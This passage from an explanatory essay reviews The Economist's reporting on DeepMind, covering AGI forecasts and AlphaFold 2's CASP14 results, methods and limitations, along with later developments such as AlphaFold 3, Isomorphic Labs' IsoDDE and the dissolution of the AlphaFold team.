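The June 2016 estimate of at least a decade held, since AGI by Hassabis's demanding definition had not arrived by the middle of 2026. AGI may not have been far off, however. *'It's Soon'*, by Kanchwala, reported that in October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years. He had long said five to ten years and had shortened this to three to five early in 2026, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* by the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026).

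Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Jason Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed that spring gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Their definition required AI to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Hassabis has an obvious interest in his company's success, but recent experience somewhat supports the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026) checked predictions against the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic.

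The Economist's account of what was missing is more outdated than its age would suggest. A single model can now hold a conversation, write software, translate and solve mathematical problems. This involves a great deal of transfer learning, although Hassabis still considers high scores on fixed tests too narrow a measure and wants to see original thought.

These models first learn from enormous quantities of human writing and only then improve through reinforcement learning. Their training is closer to that of the AlphaGo that beat Lee, which began by imitating people, than to that of AlphaGo Zero, whose approach impressed The Economist in 2017. Todd also attributes recent progress to letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer, much as AlphaGo played better with a search than with its network alone.

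## AlphaFold as a tool for science, 2020 and 2021

### Predicting a protein's shape

When Hassabis suggested in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's approach might help with protein folding, DeepMind had already been working on the problem for about a year. A protein is a chain of typically several hundred amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Many enzymes, for instance, have a pocket that fits the molecules whose reaction they speed up.

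Biologists can quickly read the order of a protein's amino acids, but measuring its shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, the main method, they have to get the protein to form a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out where the atoms are from how the rays scatter. By late 2020 they knew roughly 180m sequences but only 170,000 structures, or about one for every thousand sequences.

A computer might be able to fill the gap because many proteins, once unravelled, fold back into the same shape unaided. The sequence must therefore contain most of the necessary information. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021), a chain of 100 amino acids that tried out shapes at random would need about 10⁵² years, but most simple proteins fold within seconds. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but does not explain how the chain finds it so quickly.

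### "The shapes of things to come"

The Economist devoted much of its December 2020 report to Hassabis's comparison between proteins and Go. Both have far too many possibilities to search by brute force, and people can become good at either without being able to explain how. Hassabis had been struck by the success of amateurs at FoldIt, a 2008 video game about folding proteins, whose players talk about intuition much as Go players do. A network trained on enough examples might learn the shortcuts these players use.

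The comparison with Go explains why the problem appealed to DeepMind better than it explains how AlphaFold works. The Economist wrote that the techniques DeepMind used on proteins were best known for jobs like recognising faces and beating people at Go. That is true of deep learning in general, but AlphaGo also relied on tree search and reinforcement learning, and Bouatta and colleagues note that DeepMind had not disclosed any use of reinforcement learning in AlphaFold. The data also differ, because AlphaGo Zero could discover good moves by playing against itself, whereas someone has to measure a protein's true shape.

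The Economist hedged most of its hopes for AlphaFold, writing that it "could" speed up drug development and suggest treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's, in which misshapen proteins may play a role. John Moult, the University of Maryland biologist who co-founded CASP, thought that more protein structures could help researchers screen candidate drugs, find new uses for old ones and design proteins that catalyse chemical reactions.

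The report also included three caveats. AlphaFold 2 could not yet work out how several proteins fit together. Ken Dill compared a static structure to a photograph of a car's engine, which does not explain how the car works. The program's impact would depend on how DeepMind licensed it.

The Economist said that AlphaFold 2 had predicted the structures of several coronavirus proteins, including spike, which the virus uses to enter cells. The inclusion of spike looks like a mistake. DeepMind's announcement of the result, *AlphaFold* (2020), does not mention it. The announcement names two other proteins, ORF3a and ORF8, and reports that experiments had confirmed both predictions.

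### The score of 92.4

For each round of CASP, the organisers collect proteins whose unpublished structures experimenters have just worked out or soon will. Teams receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main measure is the GDT score. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and check one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it, the score is

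GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If the four percentages are 80, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 368/4 = 92. Moult informally counts anything above about 90 as competitive with experiment. Even so, in this example a fifth of the atoms are out by more than an ångström, which can matter to someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket.

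The Economist reported that AlphaFold 2 had "an average score of 92.4". DeepMind had called this figure a median. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the mean as 88.0 for the predictions the team ranked first, and 88.8 for the best of the five it could submit for each target. A median is a kind of average, so The Economist's sentence is defensible, but most readers would take 92.4 to be the mean.

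The two figures differ because a few poor results lower the mean. AlphaFold 2's best predictions scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 protein domains (sections that fold more or less independently) and 70 or below on five. One of these five belonged to a bacterial flagellum, a long structure in which many copies of the protein interlock, and AlphaFold 2 had to predict the shape of a single copy without information about its neighbours.

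### The lead over other teams

The Economist judged that, as an achievement in AI, AlphaFold 2 was "not quite so far ahead of the field" as AlphaGo had been. The CASP rankings suggest otherwise. They use z-scores, which measure how far a team's result on a target is above the average:

z = (team's score − average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the teams' scores vary. CASP leaves out very bad predictions when it calculates the mean and standard deviation. In CASP's *TS Analysis*, AlphaFold 2's z-scores add up to 244.0 over 92 domains, an average of 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. Those of the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, add up to 90.8, an average of 0.99.

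The first AlphaFold had won in 2018 by a much smaller margin. *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives its total on the harder targets as 68.3, against 48.2 for second place. The winner's total went from 1.4 times the runner-up's in 2018 to 2.7 times in 2020, though the comparison is rough because the two years' totals cover different sets of targets. Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020), who assessed the 2020 predictions for CASP, found that AlphaFold 2's lead grew as the targets got harder.

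AlphaGo, running on a single machine, had lost one of 500 games against other Go programs. In CASP, another group outscored AlphaFold 2 on only four of 96 targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). That is a higher rate of defeat, but AlphaFold 2's lead was probably about as large as AlphaGo's, because AlphaGo faced one opponent at a time, while AlphaFold 2 had to beat the best of more than a hundred entries on every target.

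The Economist's reason was that plenty of other groups had also made progress with machine learning, which was true. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, a reprint of *Nature*'s report, says that about half the teams mentioned deep learning in describing their methods. Automatic servers in 2020 also did about as well as the best entries of 2018. But AlphaFold 2 was still well ahead of the other teams. On moderately difficult targets, the best of them typically scored 75 and AlphaFold 2 about 90.

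### How AlphaFold 2 works

In December 2020 The Economist said it could not explain AlphaFold's method because DeepMind had not yet published it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gave the details the following July.

The program first searches databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lines up their sequences, which contain clues about shape. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain. For example, if a mutation puts a bulky amino acid at position 20, a smaller one at position 150 may make room for it. This pattern in many related proteins suggests that positions 20 and 150 are neighbours.

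AlphaFold 2 uses two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, describing how they relate in space. A network called the Evoformer updates both tables 48 times, passing information between them. Some updates to the second table work on three positions at a time, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A cannot be more than 9 from C.

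A second network turns the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly shifts and rotates them into place. It can break the chain while doing this, which lets it correct one part without moving the rest. The program then feeds its result back through both networks several times to refine it.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly by supervised learning on measured structures. To score a prediction, the training procedure aligns it with the measured structure at one amino acid and calculates how far off the atoms are, capping each error at a set limit, then repeats this for every other amino acid. DeepMind then had a trained version predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained a new network on these along with the measured structures.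 This is a little like self-play, in that the program produces some of its own training data, but there are no game rules to check that data against.

AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone in CASP was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. The paper also reports that accuracy falls sharply when the program finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that the program is much worse at proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with different proteins. The Economist's description of the task as predicting a shape "from just a list" of amino acids is a bit misleading, because the user need only supply the list but the program also uses the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins.

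### "Proteinotopia"

On 22 July 2021 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) released about 350,000 predicted structures. Chemistry World's *Machine learning delivers ‘human genome’ moment for proteins* reported that these covered the roughly 20,000 human proteins and that more than 100m others would follow. The software was already open source. This seemed the best possible answer to The Economist's question about licensing. Nine days later the newspaper welcomed the release in its leader "Proteinotopia".

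The leader's enthusiasm counts for more than the hopes in the December report, which had mostly attributed them to scientists. The leader acknowledged readers "suspicious of hype", who had some grounds for suspicion because a predicted structure can be mostly guesswork. AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 70, the backbone is generally right, and above 90, the side chains that stick out from it usually are too. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) found that 58% of the amino acids in human proteins scored above 70 and 36% above 90. Experiments had covered only 17%.

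The other 42% is not all failure, because a low score often correctly identifies a floppy stretch of protein with no fixed shape. An earlier study estimated that such stretches contain 37% to 50% of the amino acids in human proteins. But the headline number overstates how much was new. *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* compared the release with an existing collection of computer models for 11 species. On average, about a quarter of the amino acids had predictions that were both new and confident.

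The leader then turned to proteins that evolution has never made. With 20 choices at each position, a chain of only eight amino acids can have 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, different sequences. A chain of 400 can have 20⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁵²⁰, which is about 10⁴⁴⁰ times the number of atoms in the visible universe (roughly 10⁸⁰).

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Designing a protein is a different problem, because the designer starts with a job, such as breaking down a pollutant, and needs a sequence that will do it. AlphaFold 2 can help to check candidate sequences, but an entirely new protein has no natural relatives to compare it with, so AlphaFold 2 may predict its shape less accurately than those of natural proteins.

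In both the December report and the leader, The Economist chose not to mention general AI, whereas *Nature*'s report on the same CASP result reminded readers that DeepMind's long-term goal was broad, human-like intelligence. In December The Economist instead described Hassabis as having founded DeepMind in the hope of accelerating science. The omission is reasonable as a judgment on AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had built around the geometry and evolution of proteins and could do nothing else. But it left unexplained why a company with much larger ambitions was working on proteins.

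### Objections to the result

Chemistry World's *Has the protein folding problem been solved?* was much less enthusiastic than either article. It objected that AlphaFold had evaded the folding problem, because it finds correlations between sequences and shapes without explaining how a chain folds. Bouatta and colleagues largely agree, and liken the program to a powerful new laboratory technique. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who include CASP's organisers, called the results a solution, "at least for single proteins", to the classical problem of computing a protein's structure from its sequence. The disagreement is mostly about what "folding problem" means. The Economist used the phrase too, but clearly defined the task as predicting a shape.

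The magazine also objected that nobody could tell which predictions were good, so biologists would have to check them all by experiment. The confidence scores mostly solve this problem. DeepMind had mentioned them in its announcement, and in later tests on more than 10,000 recently measured proteins, they tracked the real accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. Chemistry World also worried that the training data might favour proteins that were easy to measure. But AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on CASP's hardest targets, which resembled no known structure.

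Dill also made the magazine's remaining point, that a single static structure can't capture how a protein moves. DeepMind ran into this problem during CASP with the target LmrP, a protein that pumps substances across a cell membrane by switching between two shapes, one open to the inside of the cell and one to the outside. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions were almost identical and showed only one of the shapes. The researchers had to change the program's inputs by hand to get the other, which turned out to be the shape the experimenters had measured.

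The hope that AlphaFold would speed up drug development met the strongest resistance. In Prospect's *DeepMind has predicted the shape of every protein known to science* (2022), Derek Lowe, an experienced drug researcher, said that 85% to 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, mainly because researchers targeted the wrong protein or the drug does unexpected harm. Knowing a protein's structure helps with neither problem. Ash Jogalekar, a medicinal chemist, added that even an accurate structure does not show how tightly a drug will bind to the protein. The Economist's caveats about what AlphaFold 2 could not predict had missed Lowe's objection, which would apply even if every prediction were perfect.

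### What followed

The prediction database grew to more than 200m structures in 2022, and researchers have since used it in work on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops. In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 project, shared half of the Nobel prize in chemistry. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins, which "Proteinotopia" had discussed three years earlier. AlphaFold 3, also released in 2024, extended the predictions to proteins combined with each other, DNA or potential drugs. With it, DeepMind made progress on complexes, a limitation noted in the December report.

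Medicines have been slower to arrive. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) found that by October 2026 America's drug regulator had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, and its discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. The lack of approvals is weak evidence against AlphaFold in particular, since a drug begun in 2021 could easily still be in trials, but it fits Lowe's forecast better than the more optimistic ones.

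In 2021 Hassabis also set up Isomorphic Labs, a company within Alphabet, to design drugs. In February 2026 it announced a system called IsoDDE, which it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reported that IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, the gap Jogalekar had pointed out. When it raised the $5bn in November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results but had not yet begun its first clinical trials.

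IsoDDE is proprietary, so outsiders have far less evidence with which to judge it than they had for AlphaFold 2. Any biologist could download and test AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and its strengths and weaknesses became well known because many did. Alphabet has an obvious commercial reason to keep IsoDDE proprietary, since drug development is expensive and a free tool would also help competitors. Still, The Economist's caveat about licensing has proved more important than it seemed when "Proteinotopia" appeared.

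In late July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, while others had moved to Isomorphic Labs or other Google projects, many of them more than a year earlier. The database and prediction server remained available. Moult found the break-up "not surprising", because he thought DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had solved it. But he said a string of related problems remained unsolved. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work, which was Dill's objection in 2020.

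The Economist covered protein science in 2020 and 2021 without mentioning general-purpose AI. The two subjects are now harder to treat separately, because OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose models could help design new proteins.
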